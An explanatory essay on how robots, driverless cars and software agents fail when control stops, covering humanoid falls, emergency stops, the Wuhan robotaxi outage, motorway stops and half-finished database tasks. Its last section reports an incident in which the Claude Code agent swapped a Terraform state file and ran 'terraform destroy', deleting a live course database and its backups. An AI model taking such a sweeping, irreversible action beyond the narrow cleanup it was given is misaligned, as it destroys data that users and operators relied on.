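Researchers compared a straight springy leg with a leg that has a sprung knee. Both legs can avoid a fall from the same set of states (the viability kernel), but the leg with the knee has 36% more combinations of state and landing angle that avoid one. For the straight leg, no state is safe from a fall if the landing angle can be off by more than 10.75° in either direction. The leg with the knee has safe states up to 20°. If a distribution shift made a controller's landing angles wrong by up to 15°, a robot with the knee could therefore still be safe from a fall, but one with the straight leg could not. Both legs still need a suitable angle on every hop, so the knee helps the robot tolerate bad control but not a complete loss of control.

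The subtitle of the companion paper argues that "we should build robots that can fall with grace". The reason given is that a robot that stumbles on for a few steps learns from each of them, while one that drops at once gets no reward and so learns nothing. Starting some trials in states from which a fall was unavoidable enlarged the range of controller settings from which the runner could improve by 79%, while nearly doubling its random exploration enlarged it by only 13%. In 50 trials from random initial settings, 60% more ended in success. Such trials break real hardware, so Heim and Spröwitz want robots sturdy enough to survive a fall and built so that they can still do something useful while falling.

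Their argument also affects which states count as doomed. The kernel depends on the designer's list of failures, which includes falling mainly because falls do harm. If a robot can fall harmlessly and get up again, the designer can take falls off the list, and many doomed states become viable.

### What a passive collapse does to the robot

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to such a robot in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*. They trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 m tall that weighs 35 kg, to keep its balance if possible, fall gently if not, and then stand up. Simulators for walking often end the episode when the robot falls, but theirs had to keep running through the fall. They started from five human demonstrations of falling and getting up, and cut the simulated robot's motors for up to a second at a time during training.

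One of their baselines was a "freezing" model, which despite its name goes limp, with zero torque throughout the fall. It had the highest accelerations and joint forces of the methods they compared, and the impact force on the robot's base peaked several times, sometimes above 400 N. The trained variants barely differed in peak joint force, which averaged between 41 and 43 N for each variant but varied far more from fall to fall. On that measure, most of the benefit seems to come from having any active control during the fall. In one demonstration, the robot regained its balance under their controller after half a second without torque, which is within the margin that the pendulum model suggests.

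Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simulated G1 more systematically, in 162 configurations. In 144 of them, they pushed the robot as it stood or walked, varying the direction of the push and the body part it hit. In the other 18, a single leg joint lost all torque as the robot walked. They scored contact force, the kinetic energy of the body parts, and how hard the joints hit their end stops.

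Zero torque was the worst of the four methods on all three measures (contact force, joint impacts and kinetic energy). The ordinary walking controller was second worst on contact force and joint impacts, behind even holding the starting pose. The controller trained for falling had the lowest contact force and kinetic energy, but its joint impacts were slightly harder than the fixed pose's because it used its arms. It had learned to brace each arm in a triangle, which spreads the load over several joints. An earlier version, rewarded directly for bracing, pushed its arms out straight in a way that would probably have broken them on a real robot. The final version also worked on a real G1, though a researcher switched it on at the moment of the push, so the robot did not have to detect the fall itself.

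*SafeFall*, a system by Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, includes that step. A small neural network reads the robot's joint and motion sensors 50 times a second. When it predicts that a fall is unavoidable, a second controller takes over and tries to limit the damage. The researchers trained the network on simulated walks that they disrupted in six ways, including slips, trips, delays and sensor noise. The second controller's reward weights a blow to the head or hands 1,000 times as heavily as one to the shins or shoulders. They then simulated more than 5,000 falls with four different responses:

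| Response to the fall | Average peak contact force (N) | Average peak joint torque (N·m) | Hits on protected parts such as the head and hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking controller | 4,036 | 613 | 99% |
| Hold an upright pose | 3,132 | 402 | 82% |
| Damp the joints | 3,138 | 304 | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 | 132 | 0.7% |

The contact forces are about ten times those in the study by Xu and colleagues because they are for the hardest hit anywhere on the body, while the 400 N peaks in that study were for the base alone. The headline 68% reduction in contact force is relative to the walking controller, and the reduction relative to damping is 59%. On a real G1, the researchers instead measured peak impulse over 100 milliseconds, which SafeFall reduced by 22% compared with damping.

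The two studies have different results on whether a falling robot should keep trying to walk. Shi and colleagues found that trying to walk was better than going limp, while Meng and colleagues found that it was the worst option they tested. The most likely explanation is that damping is different from going limp. A damped joint resists movement, like the closer on a heavy door, and absorbs some of the fall's energy. A manufacturer can choose in advance whether the motors damp the joints or let them go limp when commands stop.

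SafeFall's network detects a fall an average of 0.41 seconds before impact and mistakes 0.06% of stable moments for falls. At 50 readings a second, that would mean a false alarm every 33 seconds if the errors came at random, and each one would make a stable robot drop to the ground. The errors probably cluster in the wobbles the researchers caused deliberately, and there were none in the controlled pushes on the real robot. SafeFall is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground. Meng and colleagues note that falls on stairs and ledges, which it cannot handle, often cause the worst damage.

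Padding works even with the power off. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes real falls of a life-size humanoid, the PM01, after slips, trips and power loss. With soft protectors on, the robot went through more than thirty falls in a row without visible damage. The protectors reduced the area of its surface under pressures above 10 megapascals from 675 to 143 square centimetres. Padding like this reduces the damage that results from the null policy, without any need to detect the fall in time.

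### Why the emergency stop is part of the problem

Factory machines usually have a red button that cuts their power, a type of stop engineers call Stop Category 0. A factory press, a fixed robot arm or a wheeled cart is safe without power. On a walking humanoid, pressing the button carries out the null policy, and the robot falls. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, FORT Robotics' chief technology officer, Nathan Bivans, warns that this fall may be more dangerous than whatever made somebody press the button.

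Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the *fail-passive gap* in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. At Siemens, they built a 3 by 1.5 m work cell around a G1 humanoid, with a light curtain across the open side, an emergency-stop button and a safety-rated controller that sends a wireless stop command. Established methods can give a failure rate for everything up to that command. These methods can also give one for the last step in a conventional Siemens emergency stop, a pair of switches that cut the power and fail dangerously about once in 690 million hours. The humanoid has no such switches and relies on its own balance controller to bring it to a standstill and then keep it standing, and nobody has established a failure rate for that.

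Stopping also takes longer. The command reaches the robot in roughly a tenth of a second, but the robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. If it has one foot in the air, it must first put that foot down in the right place, and if it brakes too hard it can topple. In the worst case, the total is about 1.1 seconds. The standard formula for placing a light curtain uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. At that speed, a person covers about 1.8 m in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. The formula also adds an allowance for reaching through the curtain, and the robot may be walking towards the person.

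Ding and colleagues cut the wireless link in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced stop every time. Twelve successes are weak evidence, because a robot that failed one stop in five would still make twelve in a row about 7% of the time. The balance controller was also working in all twelve trials. If the controller itself has become incompetent, a stop that relies on it may fail too.

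Whether a controlled stop will work depends on the robot's state when the command arrives. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define a *safe-stoppable envelope* as the set of states from which a given fallback policy has at least a chosen probability of reaching a stable stance without a fall or collision. If falls and collisions are the failures, the states from which a stop can succeed lie inside the viability kernel. But the envelope can be much smaller than the kernel, because it depends on one particular fallback policy rather than the best possible one.

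Researchers had a G1 robot pick up an object from a conveyor, carry it and put it down, and simulated stops at many points during the task. More than a quarter of the stops failed. In most of these failures, the robot stayed standing but its upper body swung into something, because the fallback did not account for the surroundings. A neural network trained on these results flagged 94% of the unsafe moments in recordings from the real robot, but it also flagged 30% of the safe ones.

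Distribution shift weakened both the fallback and the monitor. When the researchers raised the friction of the simulated floor, the robot's feet gripped instead of sliding a little, so hard braking tipped it over. The share of unsafe states rose from 30.5% to 36.8%, and the monitor caught 75% of them, down from 89%. In other tests, the monitor caught over 99% at its most conservative setting, which Sun and colleagues consider good enough for the second of the four safety levels in IEC 61508. Three of them later worked on the Siemens study, which concludes more cautiously that a learned monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide the evidence that certification requires.

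If a robot is already outside the envelope, a controlled fall may be better than trying to stay upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that chooses between the two when it receives the stop command. In simulation, the system stopped successfully from 96.4% of about 180,000 starting states unlike those in its training, and failed from about 6,500.

### Where the draft standard stands

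No published international safety standard covers industrial robots that fall when control stops. In the proposal for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, says that the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around. A standard for legged robots came out in 2026, but it is about performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to a Russian news report, *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026).

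The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists the new safety standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee has begun its consultation. The draft covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it will not cover a humanoid robot in a home or a shop. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their sites.

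The next steps are a broader round of comments and voting across ISO, then final approval, according to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade group A3, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). Production is moving faster than the standard, with Chinese manufacturers making more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to an official quoted in Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

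### Damage to the robot and injury to people

Almost all the measurements above are of damage to the robot. An operator should count this damage separately from injury to people, with its own cost and limit, because the same fall can exceed one limit and not the other.

Laboratories often hang a humanoid robot by a rope from an overhead frame called a gantry. If the power fails, the rope holds the robot up, so the null policy does almost no harm on either count. Once someone unhooks the robot, its environment becomes fail-dangerous.

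A crouching robot falls with less energy but topples sooner. Lowering the center of mass from 0.9 m to 0.45 m halves the energy of the fall, from about 310 to 155 joules for a robot of the G1's weight, but a 1 cm lean then grows to 10 cm in 0.64 seconds instead of 0.91. If the robot is already sitting or lying on the floor, the null policy is safe. SafeFall uses the same physics when it pulls in the robot's legs to bring the pelvis down first.

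On an empty floor, a fall can wreck the robot but can't injure anyone. The floor is therefore fail-safe if the operator counts only injuries, but fail-dangerous if the operator also counts repairs. Preventing injuries depends on people staying away. A standing G1 that topples without bending lands within about 1.3 m of its feet, and a walking one can land farther away.

When a person is within that distance, injury becomes the main concern, and the fall-protection experiments are much less informative. Neither SafeFall nor the controllers in the other two training studies can sense anyone nearby. SafeFall sometimes twists the robot's waist through 180 degrees, and the triangular brace moves kinetic energy from the torso and head to the shoulders and elbows, which may land where a bystander is standing. The rewards penalize hard contacts regardless of what the robot hits, so if anything they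 would favour landing on something soft, such as a person. Industrial arms that work alongside people already have limits on how hard they may press or strike a person, but none of the three studies compares its impacts with those limits.

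## Driverless cars that stop on fast roads

A stopped car needs no control to stay upright, but on a fast road it is still a hazard because the drivers behind expect it to keep moving and have chosen their speed and distance accordingly. The harm depends on how fast they are travelling and how early they notice that the car has stopped.

A car needs some control to come to a halt. If the driving system stops sending commands at 30 m/s (108 km/h) while the car is pointing one degree away from the line of the road, the car drifts sideways at half a metre a second and leaves its lane in about two seconds. A driverless car that detects a fault is therefore supposed to brake in its lane or pull over. The null policy becomes relevant once the car has stopped, when the question is whether it can safely stay where it is.

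### How much warning the next driver needs

Suppose the next driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. From a speed $v$, the distance needed to stop is

$$D=1.5\,v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 7}.$$

At 30 m/s, a car travels 45 m while the driver reacts and another 64 m while braking, about 109 m in all. A driver who first sees the stopped car from 80 m away has 35 m left when braking starts, and hits it at $\sqrt{30^2-2\times 7\times 35}\approx 20$ m/s, or 73 km/h. At 50 km/h, the same driver stops in about 35 m, 45 m short of the stopped car.

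| Speed of the following car | Distance needed to stop | Result if the driver sees the stopped car at 80 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 35 m | Stops in time |
| 80 km/h | 69 m | Stops in time |
| 100 km/h | 97 m | Hits it at 55 km/h |
| 108 km/h | 109 m | Hits it at 73 km/h |
| 120 km/h | 129 m | Hits it at 95 km/h |

This driver can stop within 80 m from speeds up to about 88 km/h. If the driver were going just 12 km/h faster, the car would still be moving at 55 km/h when it crashed, because a car that brakes steadily loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

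On a clear, straight road a driver can see much further than 80 m, but in traffic the car in front blocks the view. A two-second gap, which is 60 m at 30 m/s, is normally enough. If the car in front brakes hard, it also needs 64 m to stop, so the gap shrinks only by the 45 m that the driver behind covers while reacting. This doesn't hold when the obstacle is already stationary. If the car in front swerves out of the lane 20 m short of a stopped car, the driver behind first sees the stopped car from about 80 m.

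The risk also grows with time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car comes along the lane every 4 seconds and that 1 driver in 10,000 notices the obstacle too late. In ten minutes 150 cars arrive, and the chance of at least one crash is about 1.5%. In two hours 1,800 arrive, and the chance is about 16%. (If a queue forms, the danger moves to the back of the queue.)

### The Wuhan outage

The Chinese internet company Baidu runs one of the largest fleets of its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police there began to receive calls about Apollo Go cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). More than 100 had stopped. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes videos of cars standing at intersections with their hazard lights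 blinking. Others stood on overpasses and elevated roads, as Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune, and some were in the middle lane of a ring road. Wuhan's ring roads are elevated, have no traffic lights and carry fast traffic, which was passing the stopped cars on both sides (AP, 2026).

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. He told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about half an hour he received an automated message giving a "network issue" as the cause. He could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. Another passenger, whose car had stopped just after a turn, left the car more easily. The screen displayed a message that help would arrive within 5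 minutes. When nobody had come after 10, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee and walked away.

Several drivers hit the stopped cars from behind (TechNode, 2026). Carscoops describes a dashcam video of an SUV hitting a robotaxi in the centre lane of a wide highway. The SUV's driver said there had been no time to react. This is probably the crash on the Dongfeng Avenue elevated road described in ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026), for which the authorities held both sides partly liable. Carscoops mentions at least two other collisions that day. Police said nobody was injured. EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) also says there were no accidents, which is hard to reconcile with the video and the liability ruling.

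By the early hours of 1 April, officers, rescue teams and Apollo Go staff had gone from car to car, freed the remaining passengers and towed the cars away. The number of cars added to the danger, because a crew that can reach one stranded car in ten minutes cannot reach a hundred in that time. A fault that stops a whole fleet therefore also leaves cars stranded for longer.

The outage was a safety failure under any strict limit if the cost function counts collisions. If it counts only injuries, the actual cost that night was zero, but the expected number of injuries is harder to judge. A hundred cars standing in traffic, some for almost two hours, might well have led to a serious injury on another night, but an unknown share of them were on slower streets.

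### What investigators and regulators did

Police put the outage down to a suspected "system malfunction". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than had a driving software failure. A commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents the lost connection as fact and says it triggered a safety strategy of stopping on the spot. Neither Baidu nor the government had confirmed this explanation by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to publish its findings, but Baidu had still not disclosed the cause in early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

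If Zhu is right, the cars' driving skill was intact and they stopped because of a rule about what to do without a connection. In that case, we can learn little from them, as from the Miami robot, about how learned behaviour breaks down.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. Later that month, three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their own safety monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, China also stopped issuing new permits, so no company could add cars, start a trial or enter another city. The review ended in late June, and some cities resumed issuing permits in July.

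A mandatory national standard, whose drafters finished the text on 16 June, addresses the suspected cause. The Phoenix commentary says a car will have to carry out a reasonable strategy with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. By 3 August people could again order rides in three Wuhan districts, according to Phoenix's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Industry sources told FintecDaily that the restarted service kept to simpler roads on the outskirts and avoided the crowded centre and the main arteries. Keeping to such roads can reduce the harm from another stall even if the cars are no less likely to stall.

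### Stalls on city streets

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had two mass stalls in San Francisco. During a power cut in December 2025, the traffic lights failed and many of its cars stopped in the streets. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that human drivers had to swerve around them. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the city's fireworks, and some ran their batteries flat. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that they stood in the road and in crowded intersections, and that Waymo's staff and the fire department needed several hours to clear them.

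A car with a flat battery is about as close to the null policy as a car can get. But the traffic around it was already crawling, so nobody was going to hit it at 73 km/h. The harm in both cases was mainly obstruction. (Two Waymo cars also caught fire that July night, after driving over small fireworks, which was a result of moving rather than of stopping.)

Obstruction can still be a safety problem, because it can delay ambulance and fire crews. In 2026 a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department said robotaxis had interfered with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had injured a person, but delaying or distracting crews puts people at risk. A stall at low speed is therefore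 much less likely to cause a violent crash, but it can still do harm. An operator who wants to test a street has to decide whether to count a delayed ambulance as a harm.

Koopman and Widen also describe an earlier mass stranding, which people blamed on a concert that had overloaded the mobile phone network. The concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if a disaster disrupted communications or cut the power to traffic lights. San Francisco's power cut was a mild version of the traffic light failure, and Wuhan was a version of the communications failure if the suspected cause is right.

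### Motorways with and without a hard shoulder

England's motorways allow a comparison between roads that doesn't involve driverless cars. National Highways, the government-owned operator, turned the hard shoulder on some busy motorways into an ordinary lane to fit in more traffic. On these "all lane running" motorways, a driver whose car breaks down must either reach one of the emergency areas spaced along the road or stop in a lane with moving traffic.

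Lancefield (2022), in *Smart motorway drivers twice as likely to be killed or injured*, reported that crashes involving a stopped vehicle killed or seriously injured 0.19 people per hundred million vehicle miles on these roads from 2016 to 2020, against 0.09 on conventional motorways. The gap was narrower for 2019 to 2023, according to National Highways' *2023 Road safety performance overview*. The table gives the overview's rates per hundred million vehicle miles, and the totals are sums of the two rows above them.

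| | No hard shoulder | Conventional motorway |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured, crashes with a stopped vehicle | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| People killed or seriously injured, all other crashes | 1.13 | 1.24 |
| Total killed or seriously injured | 1.29 | 1.34 |
| Injury collisions of any severity, with a stopped vehicle | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Injury collisions of any severity, all others | 4.89 | 4.71 |
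| Total injury collisions | 5.15 | 4.89 |

Stopping was more dangerous on the roads without a shoulder, but their overall rate of deaths and serious injuries was slightly lower. The rate was 0.06 higher for crashes with stopped vehicles and 0.11 lower for other crashes. National Highways relies on the lower overall rate when it defends the design. When slight injuries are included, however, the roads without a shoulder had about 5% more injury collisions in total.

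Removing the shoulder may not be the cause of the difference, because National Highways converted busy motorways, which may differ from the others in other ways. It also could not test the rates of death and serious injury for statistical significance, because police forces had recorded serious injuries inconsistently. Its *Smart motorways stocktake* (2023) compared converted stretches before and after the change and found that most were safer overall afterwards. Still, one would expect the higher rate of stopped-vehicle crashes if a vehicle that breaks down is more likely to stop in a live lane. These crashes also tend to be more severe than average. Across all of England's major roads, they made up 4.0% of injury collisions but caused 7.1% of deaths and serious injuries.

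The rates are per mile of traffic, so they do not show how dangerous a single stop is, but a rough estimate is possible. According to the stocktake, radar on the motorways without a shoulder was detecting about 1,900 stopped vehicles a month, or nearly 23,000 a year. In 2023 those roads carried 11.6 billion vehicle miles, and the rate for stopped-vehicle crashes was 0.10 people killed or seriously injured per hundred million vehicle miles. That works out at about 12 people, or one for every 2,000 or so detected stops. Using the five-year rate of 0.16 would make it one for every 1,200. Radar misses some stops and picks up some in emergency areas, so the true figure could be rather different.

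Even on a fast road without a shoulder, most stops hurt nobody, whereas every stall on the moving belt ended in a fall. Suppose that every competent violation, in which a skilled car breaks a safety limit or pursues the wrong goal, killed or seriously injured one person. At one casualty per 2,000 stops, stops would have to be about 2,000 times as frequent as competent violations to do the same harm.

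A road's operator can also make stalls safer. When the radar detects a stopped vehicle, staff can close the lane with a red X on the overhead signs and send a traffic officer. Officers arrive in ten minutes on average where emergency areas are more than a mile apart. The 2023 rate of 0.10 was well below the 0.19 for 2018 to 2022, although National Highways warns against drawing conclusions from one year of small numbers. The improvements came too late to stop the government from cancelling plans for new motorways of this kind in April 2023, citing drivers' lack of confidence and the cost, according to the rail and road regulator, ORR (2026).

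### When does a stop count as safe?

On a fast road with somewhere to pull off, the fallback aims for a *minimal risk condition*. J3016, the standard list of automated driving terms from the engineering body SAE International, defines this roughly as the stopped state a vehicle should reach to lower the risk of a crash "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued".

J3016 also sorts automated driving into levels. At level 3, a human must be ready to take over. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and what this involves varies with the type and extent of the system's failure. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, objects to this variation in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. He argues that if the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can still reach, the system always achieves it. A car that can only stop in its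 own lane would then qualify as level 4, and level 3 would cease to exist.

Smith proposes two terms instead. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the driving system can reach, given its own limits and those of the vehicle and the road. The *expected* one is the state it should reach given only the limits of the vehicle and the road. When a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. The same is true when a blizzard blocks the road for everyone. But if the car hits a deer and loses its sensors, it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, and stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. Smith concludes that the driving system has failed in that case, because the wheels, the brakes and the road would have allowed the car to reach the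 shoulder.

The distinction can be written with the expected cost $J_c(\pi;s)$ of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$. Let $\Pi_{\text{now}}$ be the policies that the damaged system can still carry out, and $\Pi_{\text{car}}$ those that a working system could carry out with the same vehicle on the same road. Then

$$\underbrace{\min_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{now}}}J_c(\pi;s)}_{\text{attainable}}\ \ge\ \underbrace{\min_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{car}}}J_c(\pi;s)}_{\text{expected}},$$

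because a damaged system has no options that a working one lacks. The difference between the two sides is the extra harm that comes from the driving system's own failure. As the system loses abilities, $\Pi_{\text{now}}$ shrinks, until it contains only the null policy. Doing nothing is then the best attainable policy by default, and a completely dead computer meets the circular standard perfectly. The null-policy test avoids this because it compares the cost with a limit that somebody set without reference to what the system can do.

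Lu's account suggests how Smith's terms would apply in Wuhan. His car pulled off the main carriageway, but only after the emergency call system responded. The car could evidently move and had somewhere to go, so the expected condition was the side of the road, and the car had failed to reach it when it stopped in traffic.

Even the safest available stop may be too dangerous. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that a minimal risk condition is the least risky state available, which need not be acceptable. They consider a stop in a motorway lane usually unsafe and a stop on the shoulder usually the least risky. They consider a stop in a lane in town less critical than one on a motorway because the difference in speed from other traffic is smaller. The shoulder is also dangerous. National Highways counted 26 deaths between 2019 and 2023 in collisions where a vehicle was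 entering, leaving or standing on a motorway hard shoulder, one in 15 motorway deaths.

Kröger and Brettin also look at what happens after the stop, which regulations mostly leave open. A remote operator may have to choose between leaving the car in a live lane and moving it with damaged systems. If the operator moves it, the connection could drop halfway, or the car could swerve into a faster lane. Moving it can also confuse drivers who have got used to the car standing still. Kröger and Brettin worked out these cases in brainstorming sessions and give no measured risks for them. They conclude that a car should perhaps not drive where it has no acceptable way to stop, even if it can drive there perfectly well.

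### When the fallback needs skill

Tandon and colleagues argue more broadly against treating a stop as safe. The usual approach, they say, assumes that less motion means less risk and that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. They list 11 reports from 2022 to 2026, including one of about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. They propose making cars better at following directions from people on the scene, such as a police officer waving them on. One gesture-recognition system in their review was right almost 97% of the time, though only under controlled conditions.

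The list shows that harmful stops happen, but not how often, because Tandon and colleagues chose the incidents as examples and did not count the stops that went well. It also includes cars that kept moving when they should have stopped, such as one that drove away from police officers. Better understanding of gestures would not help a car that stopped because its battery was flat.

In one of the 11 incidents, the car did harm by moving after it had stopped. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. Tandon and colleagues blame the robotaxi's sudden stop for making things worse. In Koopman and Widen's more detailed account, the robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging them underneath.

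Pulling over was the fallback, but it depended on information the car lacked about what was around and beneath it. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, it would have blocked a lane but would not have dragged anyone. On an elevated ring road, staying put could have led to another collision. A fallback that moves the car is therefore safe only if whatever the fallback relies on still works, and a designer cannot assume that pulling over is always better than stopping.

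Driverless cars can also fail by driving on when they should stop. BGR mentions 2026 reports of Waymo cars entering closed-off construction zones on freeways.

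## Software agents that leave a task half done

A car stopped in a fast lane is in danger from the traffic behind it, but a software agent that stops partway through changing a set of records can do harm even without an outside threat. The records were correct before the agent started and would have been correct once it finished, but they may be wrong when only some of the changes have been made.

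### Invariants and atomicity

Suppose an agent has to move £100 between a customer's two accounts, which hold £500 and £200. It subtracts £100 from the first and then adds £100 to the second. If it stops between the two steps, the accounts hold £400 and £200, which is £100 less in total than before, and the customer would have been better off if the agent had never started.

The rule that the total must stay the same is an *invariant*, a condition that valid data always meets. An operation is *atomic* if it either happens completely or has no effect. Databases make transfers atomic by grouping the steps into a *transaction*. If the program stops before it *commits* the transaction (makes it final), the database undoes any changes made in it.

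A half-done task can be undone if all its changes are in one system that can reverse them. But an AI agent may edit files, add rows to a database and call another company's web service in one task. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) points out that engineers know how to undo changes in each of these systems separately, but that undoing a task means returning all of them to the same point. The invariants, or conditions that must stay true, also differ from task to task. For a coding agent, one might be that the program still compiles and passes its tests.

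The transfer is fail-safe before the first step and after the second, and fail-dangerous in between.

### When more skill does more harm

Now take a longer task with 20 steps. The agent completes each step with probability $q$ and stops at its first error. The data is inconsistent after any of steps 5 to 14. The agent completes exactly $k$ steps and then stops with probability $q^k(1-q)$, so the chance that it leaves the data inconsistent is

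$$\sum_{k=5}^{14}q^k(1-q)=q^5-q^{15}.$$

Here $q^5$ is the chance that the agent gets into the dangerous stretch, and $q^{15}$ is the chance that it gets out again.

| Chance of completing each step, $q$ | Enters the stretch | Stops inside it | Finishes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 3% | Almost never |
| 0.80 | 33% | 29% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 38% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 31% | 36% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 17% | 67% |
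| 0.999 | 99.5% | 1% | 98% |

The risk first rises with competence and then falls, with a peak at $q=3^{-1/10}$, or about 0.90. It is low at first because a clumsy agent rarely reaches the stretch. An agent that operates a phone and never finds the right app, for example, leaves everything as it was. Once an agent is inside the stretch, more skill always lowers the chance that it stops there. That chance is $1-q^{10}$, which falls from 99.9% at $q=0.5$ to 65% at $q=0.9$ and 18% at $q=0.98$.

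A small loss of competence can be worse here than a large one, whereas on the moving belt any loss raised the risk. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of inconsistent data. An agent with $q=0.99$ stays within it, at 9%. If a distribution shift lowers $q$ to 0.95, the chance rises to 31%, which is a safety failure. If the shift lowers $q$ to 0.6, the chance is only 8%, which is within the limit.

This result assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, that a failed step changes nothing, and that nobody repairs the data afterwards. It also depends on where the inconsistent stretch falls. If the data were inconsistent after steps 1 to 10 instead, the peak would be 72%, at about $q=0.79$, so low skill would give much less protection.

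The assumption that the agent stops at its first error matters most. If it can retry each failed step once, a $q$ of 0.9 becomes 0.99, and the chance of stopping inside the stretch falls from 38% to 9%. But retrying is safe only if the failed step changed nothing. If the agent acts erratically after an error instead of stopping, it can damage the data at any point in the task.

### The DataTalks.Club incident

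On the evening of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the live system behind DataTalks.Club's online courses, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer in charge, gives his account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases to match a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a record of the resources it manages. Claude had recommended a separate setup for the new website, but Grigorev added it to the one that ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Events then went as follows:

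1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without a record of any existing resources, Terraform began to create everything again.
2. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new resources and cancelled the command. By then Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, with the state file in it, and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
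4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent gave up on deleting the duplicates individually and announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead.

The command deleted the database and its automatic backups, along with the servers and the surrounding network. One of the database's tables had 1,943,200 rows. AWS support staff found a backup that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion.

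The interruption in step 2 caused only the duplicates. The course platform was still running, and if the agent had stopped for good when it gave up on the individual deletions, the students would probably have noticed nothing. Doing nothing was safe at that point, apart from the bill for the spare resources. Later errors caused the deletion: the swapped state file, the choice of such a sweeping command, and Grigorev's decision to let it run unchecked. The same command, run with the state file from the cancelled attempt, should have removed only the duplicates. The agent carried out the destruction efficiently, so the incident is closer to a competent violation than to a stall.

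Stopping a task partway can create cleanup work that finishing it would have avoided. When a Terraform run fails partway, the tool records its changes in a state file and exits without undoing them. HashiCorp, the company that makes Terraform, warns in its tutorial *Apply Terraform configuration* that this may leave the infrastructure in an invalid state. The user has to fix the problem and run the command again, which requires an accurate state file. HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* also warns that restoring an old state file can lead to unintended changes if it doesn't match the current configuration.

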